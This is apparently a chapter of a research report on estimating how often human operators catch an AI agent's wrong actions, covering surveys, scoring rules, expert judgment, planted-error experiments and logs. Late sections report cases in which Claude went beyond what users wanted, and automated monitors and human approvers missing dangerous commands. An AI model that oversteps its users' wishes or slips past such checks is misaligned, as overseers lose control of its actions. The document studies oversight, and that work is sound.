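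Researchers cannot correct self-predictions by subtracting a fixed amount from each, because the direction of the error varies. Juster's households underestimated their purchases. In the larger survey, their answers implied that 12% would buy a new car within six months, but 17% did, even though a strike had made new cars scarce. The error may also vary with culture. When children at a summer school on Mallorca predicted how many sweets they would give away, those from countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted. Researchers who survey operators in several countries could therefore mistake differences in self-prediction for differences in behaviour.

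Self-predictions are not much better at showing which operators will intervene more often than others. In one of the voting studies Dunning describes, people's predictions about whether they would vote correlated .51 with whether they did. Predictions by strangers who had five pieces of information about each person correlated .48. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review by Dunning, Heath and Suls (2004), cites an average correlation of .29 between people's views of their own abilities and their performance. The correlation was .47 in athletics, where feedback is immediate and objective, and .04 for managerial competence. Operators seldom find out which errors they missed, so the feedback they get is more like a manager's than an athlete's.

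People are also too confident in individual predictions. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes experiments from 1990 by Vallone, Griffin, Lin and Ross and by Dunning and colleagues, with more than 10,000 judgments in total. Participants predicted their own behaviour and that of others, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 10 to 15%. Asking operators about others therefore does not remove overconfidence, and a question about operators in general is probably safer than one about a named colleague.

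### Stated and actual reliance on AI

Recent studies have found a similar gap between what people think of an AI system and how they use it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials, more often than their ratings alone would suggest.

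Without feedback, participants relied on good and bad advisors alike, but their ratings reflected some of the difference in quality. They had apparently noticed evidence that they did not act on. A survey might therefore show that operators notice a problem even when the log records no intervention.

A second experiment, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compared participants' answers to a questionnaire on trust and the intention to rely on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation across participants was .425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured how similar participants' final plans were to the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Plans were slightly less similar to the advice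 when participants were more confident in themselves (coefficient −0.03) and slightly more similar when they were more confident in the AI (0.02).

All of these are ratings of trust or confidence, so a rating of 2.5 out of 7 cannot be subtracted from 61%. They are good evidence that attitudes predict reliance only loosely, but we cannot use them to calculate by how many percentage points an operator's stated probability of overriding an AI would be wrong. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an experiment on decision support in industry, distinguishes participants' stated willingness to use a system again, which it calls "intended reliance", from whether they accept its recommendations.

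### Paying for accurate answers

Operators may answer carelessly, or say what they think their manager wants to hear. One remedy is to pay them with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people can expect to earn the most by reporting what they really believe. The best-known example is the quadratic score. If x is the probability that a person reports, the payment is

a − b(1 − x)² if the event happens, and a − bx² if it does not

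where a and b are fixed amounts of money. If the person really believes that the probability is p, they can expect to earn

a − b[p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²] = a − bp(1 − p) − b(x − p)²

The report x appears only in the last term, which reduces the payment unless x equals p, so operators earn the most on average by reporting honestly.

However, some people care about more than their average earnings. Suppose a and b are both $8 and someone believes the probability is 80%. An honest report earns $7.68 if the event happens and $2.88 if it doesn't, or $6.72 on average. A report of 50% earns $6 in either case, which a cautious person might prefer.

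Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, solve this problem by paying in chances to win a prize. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins if the squared error, (1 − x)² or x², is smaller than that number. The overall chance of winning is

1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

which is again highest when x equals p. Since the only possible outcomes are winning and not winning, a cautious person has the same reason to be honest as a gambler. In Hossain and Okui's experiment, participants reported probabilities closer to the true ones under this rule than under the quadratic score. Some of the radiologists who read X-rays for Agarwal and colleagues could win a bonus under the same rule.

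Explaining the rule to participants can make their reports less accurate. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them for that probability. Anyone who understood the task could repeat the number. Students who saw how each report would affect their chances often gave a different number, usually one closer to 50%. Those who didn't see these figures made fewer false reports, with no consistent bias. Another group learned the figures gradually from feedback after each round, and became less accurate as they did. In an earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), error rates under full information exceeded 40%, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive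 Compatibility"* later reanalysed the data and confirmed the bias towards 50%.

The figures show why this happens. A student who knows that the probability of red is 80% and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. With a report of 70%, the chances are 91% and 51%. The lower report reduces the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because blue is much less likely than red, but it looks better because it adds 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and takes away only 5 if it is red.

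Such a small penalty is a problem when the true probability is low. An operator with a needless-intervention rate of 5% who reports 15% also loses just one percentage point, but the predicted number of needless blocks rises from 490 to 1,470. The bias can also hide a difference between groups. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study of gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women only if participants did not see the figures.

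A sensible compromise is to tell operators that an honest answer gives them the best chance of winning, and to show the exact figures only to those who ask. Paying operators may not be necessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarizes an online experiment in which Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared such payment rules with simple unpaid questions and found that the rules' theoretical advantages did not always produce better data.

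Paying people for accurate predictions backfires when they predict their own behaviour, because they can change the behaviour to fit the prediction. An operator who expects to block 60% of a certain kind of action and reports this honestly has a 76% chance of winning under the binarized rule. If the same operator reports 100% and blocks every such action, or reports 0% and approves every one, they are certain to win. The rule rewards operators for being predictable, which is easiest if they stop judging each case on its merits.

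A different scoring formula would not avoid this problem. Hossain and Okui cite a proof that no scoring rule can reliably reveal someone's belief about an event in which they have a personal stake, unless the researcher knows exactly how much the stake is worth to them. Operators have a personal stake in their own record even without a bonus.

Predictions about colleagues avoid the problem as long as the person predicting cannot influence the result. The safest method is to ask operators to predict decisions already made at another site, without telling them what was decided. Operators on the same shift could agree on an answer in advance, and they might exaggerate if they thought a low figure would lead to job cuts or extra training.

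Even an unpaid question might affect behaviour, since someone who has just said they would block a suspicious payment may feel obliged to do so. If the same people will also take part in an experiment, the researcher can ask a random half the questions before it and the rest after it, then check whether the two halves behaved differently.

### Expert judgment in nuclear safety

Nuclear risk analysts faced the same problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They needed probabilities for operators' errors but had few records, partly because people who fear punishment do not report their mistakes. *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities* (Seaver and Stillwell, 1983) describes several ways to obtain these probabilities from experts.

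The simplest method is to ask each expert for the probability. Seaver and Stillwell call this direct numerical estimation, and it is also known as absolute probability judgment. They expect reasonable estimates of probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, which includes most of the catch rates in the invented example, but warn that people find very small probabilities extremely difficult to estimate. For rare errors they prefer odds on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 is the same as from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000.

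The choice of experts matters. Seaver and Stillwell point out that weather forecasters give excellent probabilities for rain and temperature, but that their skill does not carry over to other subjects. Likewise, an engineer who built an AI agent may know how often it fails but have no idea how often a tired operator would notice.

Paired comparisons start without numbers, and Seaver and Stillwell rank them first for the quality of the judgments. In a hypothetical example, ten operators compare three kinds of wrong action in pairs and say which of each pair their colleagues would be more likely to let through. Eight choose file actions over payments, seven choose file actions over changes to access rights, and six choose changes to access rights over payments.

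The next step is to convert each share into a normal deviate, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. For 80%, 70% and 60%, the deviates are 0.84, 0.52 and 0.25. Each deviate is positive for the action that more operators chose and negative for the other. An action's scale value is the average of its deviates, including a zero for its comparison with itself. The scale values are 0.46 for file actions, −0.09 for access rights and −0.36 for payments.

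To turn these values into probabilities, the method assumes that

log₁₀ p = a × scale value + b

where p is the probability of a miss. Two known probabilities are enough to find a and b. In the running example the operator misses 20% of wrong payments and 60% of wrong file actions, which gives a = 0.58 and b = −0.49. The estimate for changes to access rights is then about 0.29, or a catch rate of 0.71.

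The formula is the weakest part of the method, and Seaver and Stillwell admit there is little evidence for the logarithmic relationship. The method also needs some disagreement among the judges, because a unanimous choice would correspond to an infinite deviate. Around eight judges can give reasonably reliable results, but the number of pairs rises from 3 for three actions to 36 for nine.

The Success Likelihood Index Method starts from the conditions under which people work. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) illustrates it with an operator who must recognise that an emergency feed-water pump has failed and intervene by hand. Judges first agree on the factors that affect success. They give the most important factor a weight of 100, weight the others relative to it, and divide each weight by the total. Then they rate the actual conditions on each factor from 0, the worst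 credible in a real plant, to 100, the best credible.

| Factor | Weight | Share of total weight | Rating | Share × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of information | 100 | 0.50 | 70 | 35.0 |
| Training | 50 | 0.25 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Time available | 30 | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Procedures | 20 | 0.10 | 50 | 5.0 |
| Success likelihood index | | | | 46.5 |

To convert the index into a probability, Embrey and colleagues use two anchor tasks with known failure probabilities. One has an index of 80 and fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the other has an index of 20 and fails once in 100. They assume that

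log₁₀(probability of success) = a × index + b

The logarithms of 0.999 and 0.99 are −0.000434 and −0.004365. Dividing their difference, 0.003931, by the 60 points between the anchors gives a = 0.0000655, and b is then −0.00567. For an index of 46.5, the logarithm is about −0.0026 and the probability of success is 0.994, so the operator fails about 6 times in 1,000.

Using the logarithm of the failure probability gives a different answer. The logarithm falls from −2 to −3 over the same 60 points, so at 46.5 it is −2.44, which means the operator fails 3.6 times in 1,000. Both calculations use the same judges' opinions, but one estimate is 1.7 times the other. The logarithmic version is better supported, because Embrey and colleagues used the logarithm of the error probability when they tested the method on a larger set of tasks.

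That test gave mixed results. Eight judges assessed 21 tasks with known error rates, and the correlation between the index and the logarithm of the error probability was −.47, too weak to rule out chance. It strengthened to −.60 when Embrey and colleagues replaced the judges' weights with equal ones, and to −.71 when they also removed three poorly described tasks. They had reasons for both changes, but made them after seeing the first result, so −.71 is probably too favourable. An earlier pilot study had reached .98 with six tasks.

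The method is attractive for oversight because the quality of information is one of its factors. If the judges thought that a new display would raise the information rating from 70 to 90, the index would rise by 10 points and the second version of the formula would put failures at 2.5 in 1,000. But the judges also chose to give information half the total weight, so the predicted benefit is as much their opinion as the rating is. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has continued to rely on experts for such numbers, and its later method, ATHEANA, also uses their judgment to estimate the probability of unsafe actions.

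### Using stated probabilities

Stated probabilities are most useful for choosing which information conditions to test. Suppose that 20 operators of the invented agent see the current screen and a sketch of a new one that highlights changed account numbers. They put their own catch rate at 0.85 with the current screen and 0.86 with the new one, but expect their colleagues to improve from 0.70 to 0.80. The experiments on self-prediction suggest that the predictions about colleagues are the better guide, so the new screen is worth testing. None of the four figures should go into a safety argument as it stands. The true catch rate with the current screen is 0.60, so 80 of the 200 wrong actions get through, while an estimate of 0.85 would predict only 30.

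Rankings can also be wrong. Bogg and Birrell expected that people monitoring automated vehicles remotely would miss more of the vehicles in trouble when they had no amber alert, but these people missed fewer. A survey can narrow a dozen possible designs to three or four, but someone still has to test those.

Stated probabilities can also serve as a prior, a starting estimate that observations gradually replace. A researcher might give the colleagues' figure of 0.70 the same weight as ten observed cases, seven of them catches. If operators then catch 30 of 50 wrong actions in an experiment, the combined estimate is 37 out of 60, or 0.62. The weight depends on how much the researcher trusts the survey, and it should be low unless earlier surveys of similar operators have proved accurate. Researchers can correct the answers statistically once they can compare them with observed decisions.

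For events that are too rare or too dangerous to stage, such as an AI agent wiping a hospital's records, there may never be enough observations of how operators respond to replace the prior. Expert judgment may then be the only source of an estimate, and it is better to report a range than a single figure. Embrey and colleagues ask judges for upper and lower limits that they are 95% certain contain the true value. People tend to be overconfident, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. If oversight looks worthwhile at a catch rate of 0.8 but not at 0.4, and the experts' range includes both, their estimates don't show whether oversight is worthwhile.

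## Watching operators decide on cases with planted errors

Researchers can watch how operators decide on cases with known right answers, rather than rely on what operators say they would do. Some of these cases contain planted errors, which are machine decisions that the researcher knows to be wrong and has mixed with ordinary ones. Every intervention is then either a catch or needless, so one experiment yields both q1 and q0.

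### Preparing the cases

The researcher has to settle the right answers before anyone takes part. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether an AI agent had completed its tasks correctly. During the study, the researchers realised that "Insufficient" was also a valid answer for several of their examples. That does little harm in an exploratory study, but researchers measuring the catch rate would be unsure which answers to count as misses. One precaution is to have two experts judge every case independently and to drop the cases on which they disagree. The remaining cases will be clearer than those operators see at work, so the measured catch rate will probably be somewhat too high.

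A simple way to plant an error is to change one detail in a correct decision, such as the last digits of an account number. The machine's own past mistakes are better if there are enough of them, because an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than a real one.

The error should usually be detectable from what the operator can see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) met this condition in *Looks Fine to Me*, the coding-agent study mentioned earlier. They planted defects in short Python programs that the agent wrote for the 36 participants. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. The code ran and passed the automatic checks, but participants could find the defect by reading the code, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and noticing that the balance was not zero.

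Planted errors can differ greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed the refund defect 75% of the time and the hardest of the six defects 8% of the time, a difference that had not shown up in pilot tests. An average over six defects therefore depends heavily on which six the researchers chose. It is safer to plant several errors of each type, in the proportions found at work.

Participants should not know which cases contain errors, or how many do. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three of six tasks. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects (28%) before seeing their results and 18 of 35 (51%) afterwards. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". The 28% figure is therefore the better guide to how people behave when nobody has warned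 them. Unless operators get feedback at work, the researcher should withhold it until the end.

The order of the cases can also matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but the result is a good reason to randomize the order.

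The stakes of real work are hard to reproduce in an experiment. One of the programmers explained that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Researchers can pay operators for catching errors, but they must then also deduct money for needless interventions, or the best strategy is to block everything. A reasonable choice is to set the payment and the deduction in the same ratio as the harm that a missed error and a needless intervention would cause at work. The workload should also match that of the real job. If operators normally review fifty actions an hour while answering emails, an experiment in which they review ten an hour in a quiet room will overestimate how many errors they notice.

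### The study in the running example

Suppose the company with the AI agent runs such an experiment. Thirty operators each see 50 proposed actions on their usual screen, and 10 are wrong. Half of the wrong actions are payments and half are file actions, the same split as in their normal work. The operators approve or block each action and get no feedback on how well they did.

| Invented study | Wrong actions | Blocked | q1 | Right actions | Blocked | q0 |
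|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 150 | 120 | 0.80 | 120 | 12 | 0.10 |
| File actions | 150 | 60 | 0.40 | 1,080 | 48 | 0.04 |
| All | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 1,200 | 60 | 0.05 |

The catch rate (q1) and the needless-intervention rate (q0) are the same as at work, but the override rate is 16% (240 out of 1,500) instead of 6.1%, because 20% of the actions in the study are wrong, compared with 2% at work. The override rate from an experiment is therefore of no use outside it. The researcher should combine q1 and q0 from the study with the share of errors at work, bearing in mind that operators may behave differently when errors are as common as they are in the study.

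Planting so many errors saves a lot of time. If only 2% of the actions were wrong, each operator would have to review 500 actions to see ten errors, and the study would need 15,000 decisions instead of 1,500.

The 300 decisions on wrong actions still contain less information than 300 decisions by different people would, because decisions by the same operator tend to be similar.

### Following a missed error step by step

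The coding study is the real experiment closest to this example. Its participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, a catch rate of 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded what participants typed, ran and asked the agent, which let them work out how far each person got.

| Step | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
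| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two of the 28 successes came about without a check aimed at the task's requirements.

Most of the failures occurred early. In 23 tasks, participants checked the code only in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five other tasks, the evidence was on the screen but participants misread it.

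In four tasks, participants recognised the defect but failed to repair it. These count as catches if an operator only needs to block a bad action, but not if a programmer has to deliver working code. A study that records both recognition and repair can be used for either kind of job. Counting recognition instead of repair raises the catch rate here to 32 of 71, or 45%.

The steps also show why counting how often operators check is not enough. Participants went beyond the required check in 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect through a check aimed at the requirements rose from 31% to 54%. In the second round, they chose better checks and read the results more accurately.

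Dissanayake and colleagues looked for easier ways to tell good oversight from bad, but none of the measures they tried can yet replace planted errors. Participants' confidence was almost useless, because in 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs either. Participants did spend longer on the tasks in which they dealt with the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but finding and repairing a defect takes time, so the extra minutes may be a result of the catch as well as a cause.

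The 39% figure applies to six particular defects and to people aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects and the six beginners 17%. Each person had only two hidden defects, which is too few to tell much about any individual. The 39% also excludes defects that the automatic checks exposed, which participants found easily, so an employer whose tests expose most of an agent's mistakes could expect a higher overall catch rate.

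### Twenty out of twenty

Car makers often ask the stricter question of whether almost every driver could take over if an assistance system failed. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls the share of people who could keep control "controllability". Under an industry code of practice from 2006, if all 20 participants in a test keep control, the maker may infer that at least 85% of drivers would.

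Forster, Naujoks and Keinath (2021), in *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces*, explain where this rule comes from. If each driver keeps control with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n do so is

P(no failures) = pⁿ

With p = 0.85 and n = 20, this is 0.039. A car that only 85% of drivers could control would pass the test about once in 26 attempts, so a pass is good evidence that the true share is higher. To find the lowest share that the result supports with 95% confidence, set the probability of a perfect result to 5% and solve for p:

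p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86

The 95% describes the test method, not the probability that at least 86% of drivers can control this particular car. If the true share were below 86%, fewer than one test in twenty would end with a perfect result.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of participants:

n = ln 0.05 / ln p

For p = 0.85 the answer is 18.4, so 19 participants are enough, one fewer than the rule requires. For p = 0.99 it is 298.1, so 299 participants with no failures are needed. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the acceptable share of failures, which gives 20 participants for 15% and 300 for 1%.

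The number rises quickly if anyone fails. Forster and colleagues calculated how many participants a test needs for each number of failures:

| Share to be shown | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

People easily confuse the share of successes in a sample with the share that the sample supports for the wider population. A US guideline on driver distraction accepts a device if 21 of 24 participants meet its limits for glances away from the road. That is 87.5% of the sample, but according to Forster and colleagues it supports a share of only around 70% among drivers in general.

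Small tests also reject many good designs. If 95% of drivers can control a car, the probability that all 20 drivers in a test will do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the car fails almost two times in three. Even if 99% can, it fails about one time in five. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that fewer than 85% of drivers can control the car.

The calculation assumes that the participants resemble the drivers who will use the car, that the test situation is about as difficult as the real one, and that participants do not influence one another. The researcher must also fix the number of participants and the definition of failure in advance. Suppose a company tests 20 drivers, sees one failure, and adds ten more drivers, hoping to reach 29 out of 30. The probability of passing a car that only 85% of drivers can control then rises from 3.9% to 6.6%, above the test's 5% limit. Forster and colleagues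 advise against adding participants this way.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but in the running example each of the thirty operators makes ten decisions, and decisions by the same person may not be independent. If the operators had blocked all 300 wrong actions, the company could count each operator as one trial and conclude with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such operators catch all ten errors in a test like this one, since 0.05^(1/30) is 0.905. Claiming a catch rate of at least 99% would require treating all 300 decisions as independent.

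Forster and colleagues consider tests with more than 100 participants impossible in practice. For the highest levels, where requirements are strictest, they recommend expert assessments, even though experiments were meant to replace expert judgment. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) likewise allows companies to approve a design based on driver tests, expert assessments or both.

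### The rule on a test track

In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich applied the rule of 20 to Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. Twenty people with no experience of such systems drove with Autopilot on a German test track, and 19 others drove the same car manually. The experimenters told the participants that the study was about the car's use and comfort.

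Each participant followed another car for about half an hour. An experimenter then took a crash target out of a tent and placed it in the lane. The car in front swerved around it roughly one second before impact, and Autopilot could not avoid a collision without the driver's help.

Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the target, so the system failed the test. By the same calculation as before, 17 successes out of 20 support a controllability of at least 66%. None of the 19 manual drivers hit it, which supports a controllability of at least 85%.

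The difference in collisions could still be due to chance (p = .079). Wiggerich found a clearer difference in how close the drivers came to a crash, measured by the time left before impact if nothing changed. At the most dangerous moment, Autopilot drivers had 1.3 seconds left on average and manual drivers had 3.8 (p < .001). Half of the Autopilot drivers had less than one second. Measuring how close people come to failing can therefore reveal a difference that counting failures would reveal only with many more drivers.

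Inattention may not explain the whole difference. Autopilot was set to its closest following distance, while the manual drivers chose their own, and those who kept further back had more time to react.

The design measures the catch rate realistically but yields little data. It works only once per driver, because anyone who has encountered one hidden target will expect another. Half an hour of driving therefore produces one observation, whereas each operator in the running example contributes ten decisions on wrong actions. The pass criteria also ignore needless interventions, so a driver who braked repeatedly for no reason during the half hour and then stopped in front of the target would pass.

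### Separating automation bias from ordinary mistakes

The manual drivers also serve as a baseline. If they had hit the target too, Wiggerich could not have blamed Autopilot for the three collisions. Without a similar baseline, a catch rate does not show how many misses result from automation bias and how many from the difficulty of the task itself.

In the running example, operators miss 40% of the agent's errors. The company could give the same cases to a second group who carry out the payments and file actions themselves, without seeing the agent's proposals. If this group got 25% of the cases wrong, the agent's wrong proposals would account for the other 15 percentage points. Warnings about relying too much on the agent could at best remove those 15 points, while reducing the remaining 25 would require better information or simpler tasks.

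Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre included such a group in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public solve sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then showed the professionals 12 pairs of these people and asked whom they would hire or lend to.

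About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from producing discriminatory choices. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Some participants overrode its recommendations to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. These results support both of the usual worries about oversight, that people accept bad advice and that they reject good advice.

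According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed the AI in 55% of cases. The other 45% is not a catch rate, because someone who tossed a coin would disagree with the AI on half of the pairs. More importantly, no single recommendation was known to be discriminatory. If an AI prefers one man to one woman, he may well be the better applicant, and the discrimination appears only in the pattern over many decisions. To measure a catch rate, the researchers would need a standard for each pair, such as which applicant solved more sums. But they would then be measuring how well overseers catch bad predictions, which is a different skill from catching unfair ones.

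The payments show how much the stakes matter. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the borrower repaid more. The generic, discriminatory AI was also better at predicting who would do well. In hiring, it was about 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair AI. Participants who followed the discriminatory AI were probably doing what paid best. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

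In a summary for the Commission, EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for overseers whose pay depends on performance, which is true of many recruiters and bank employees. It does not show what would happen if employers rewarded overseers for correcting unfair recommendations, or gave them the clear rules participants asked for on when to override the AI.

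### Rejections that are not catches

An experiment can record every intervention without providing a catch rate. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone in ten critical situations. In each situation, they had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the others as unsafe.

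| Actions available | Times participants rejected all, out of 700 decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22 | 3.1% |
| Two | 11 | 1.6% |
| Four | 6 | 0.9% |
| Six | 11 | 1.6% |

In the first nine situations, the AI always left a safe action available, so anyone who rejected everything made a mistake. The 1 to 3% rejection rate is therefore closer to a rate of needless intervention than to a measure of how often people oppose an AI. The tenth situation was the only one in which every available action led to a crash.

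With about 70 people in each group, roughly 70 of the 700 decisions concerned that last situation. The group with one action made 22 rejections in total, so its members could have rejected the bad recommendation anywhere from 0% of the time, if none of the rejections came in that situation, to 31%, if all of them did.

Even the split by situation would not give a useful catch rate. Some of the actions in the tenth situation looked plausible, so participants had little reason to reject them, and rejecting them all could not have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues suggest that people rarely rejected every action because doing so could not resolve the situation. A better test would make the bad recommendation recognisable and let the operator prevent the crash by refusing it.

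Faas and colleagues instead studied when overseers feel responsible for a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but having more than two made no significant difference. Having only one option may also lower the catch rate, because an operator who does not feel responsible has less reason to step in. A researcher could test this by giving some operators one option and others several, planting the same recognisable errors for both groups, and comparing how many each group catches.

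## Estimating the probability from operating records

Organisations that use automated systems often already record what their operators do. These records cover real work with real stakes, usually include far more cases than an experiment can, and cost little to analyse. But unlike in an experiment, researchers did not prepare the cases, so they don't know which of the machine's decisions were wrong.

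### What a log contains

A typical log lists each decision the machine proposed, whether the operator approved, blocked or edited it, and the times of the proposal and the response. It may also include the machine's confidence and a reason that the operator picked from a menu. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers one year of records from a hospital in Medina where a computer warns doctors about drugs that may interact. Doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings, or 92%. Their most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27%).

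If a doctor dismisses a warning and then adjusts the dose as it recommended, the log still records an override. The log also doesn't show whether doctors who promised to monitor their patients did so.

Approvals can be just as ambiguous. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve one action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. One logged approval may therefore cover fifty actions, of which the user saw only the first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can write rules that approve commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had done so by June 2026, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

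The override rate also depends on which actions the researcher includes. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely, and 720 would have required a user's approval. A user who rejected 3% of the requests would intervene about 22 times, or in 0.2% of all actions. Both percentages can be useful, but the error share e must cover the same set of actions as the override rate.

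Response times show when an approval came too quickly for a proper review, such as when a user approves a long command half a second after it appears. A slow response is harder to interpret, because the user may have been reading carefully or may have been away from the screen.

### The errors nobody caught

In the running example, an expert who checked all 610 blocks would find the 120 that stopped a wrong action. The operator also approved 80 wrong actions, but nothing distinguishes them from the right ones among the 9,390 approvals. As far as the company can tell, the catch rate could therefore be anywhere from 1.3%, if every approved action was wrong, to 100%, if none was.

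The company learns of some missed errors later, for example when a supplier complains that a payment never arrived. If it counted 15 such complaints as all of its misses, it would calculate a catch rate of 120 out of 135, or 0.89 instead of 0.60. Complaints also reveal some kinds of error more readily than others, since people notice a missing payment sooner than a deleted folder that nobody opens until next year.

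Tests of automated monitors have the same gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in place of a human approver. In a test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier's miss rate on dangerous actions that nobody noticed is unknown, and could well be higher.

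### Approval rates for coding agents

In the same post, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 it reported 97% and argued that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but a perfect overseer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. The rate may also reflect that plans need changes more often than single commands do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Users who have corrected the plan may therefore see less need to examine each step.

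Experienced users also oversee the agent differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A study that looked only at answers to permission prompts would miss these interruptions.

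However, many interruptions are not catches. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been just as vigilant as before and intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes.

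Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous command by planting one. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, in each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through.

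The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. The decline over a session may also be partly a selection effect, because testers who approve quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many users. That change altered which requests people see, so approval rates from before and after August 2026 are not comparable.

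### Overrides of clinical alerts

Hospitals have much longer records of overrides. In these records, the machine's decision is a warning, and the doctor intervenes by prescribing the drug anyway. An override is a catch if the warning was unnecessary, and a needless and possibly harmful intervention if the warning mattered.

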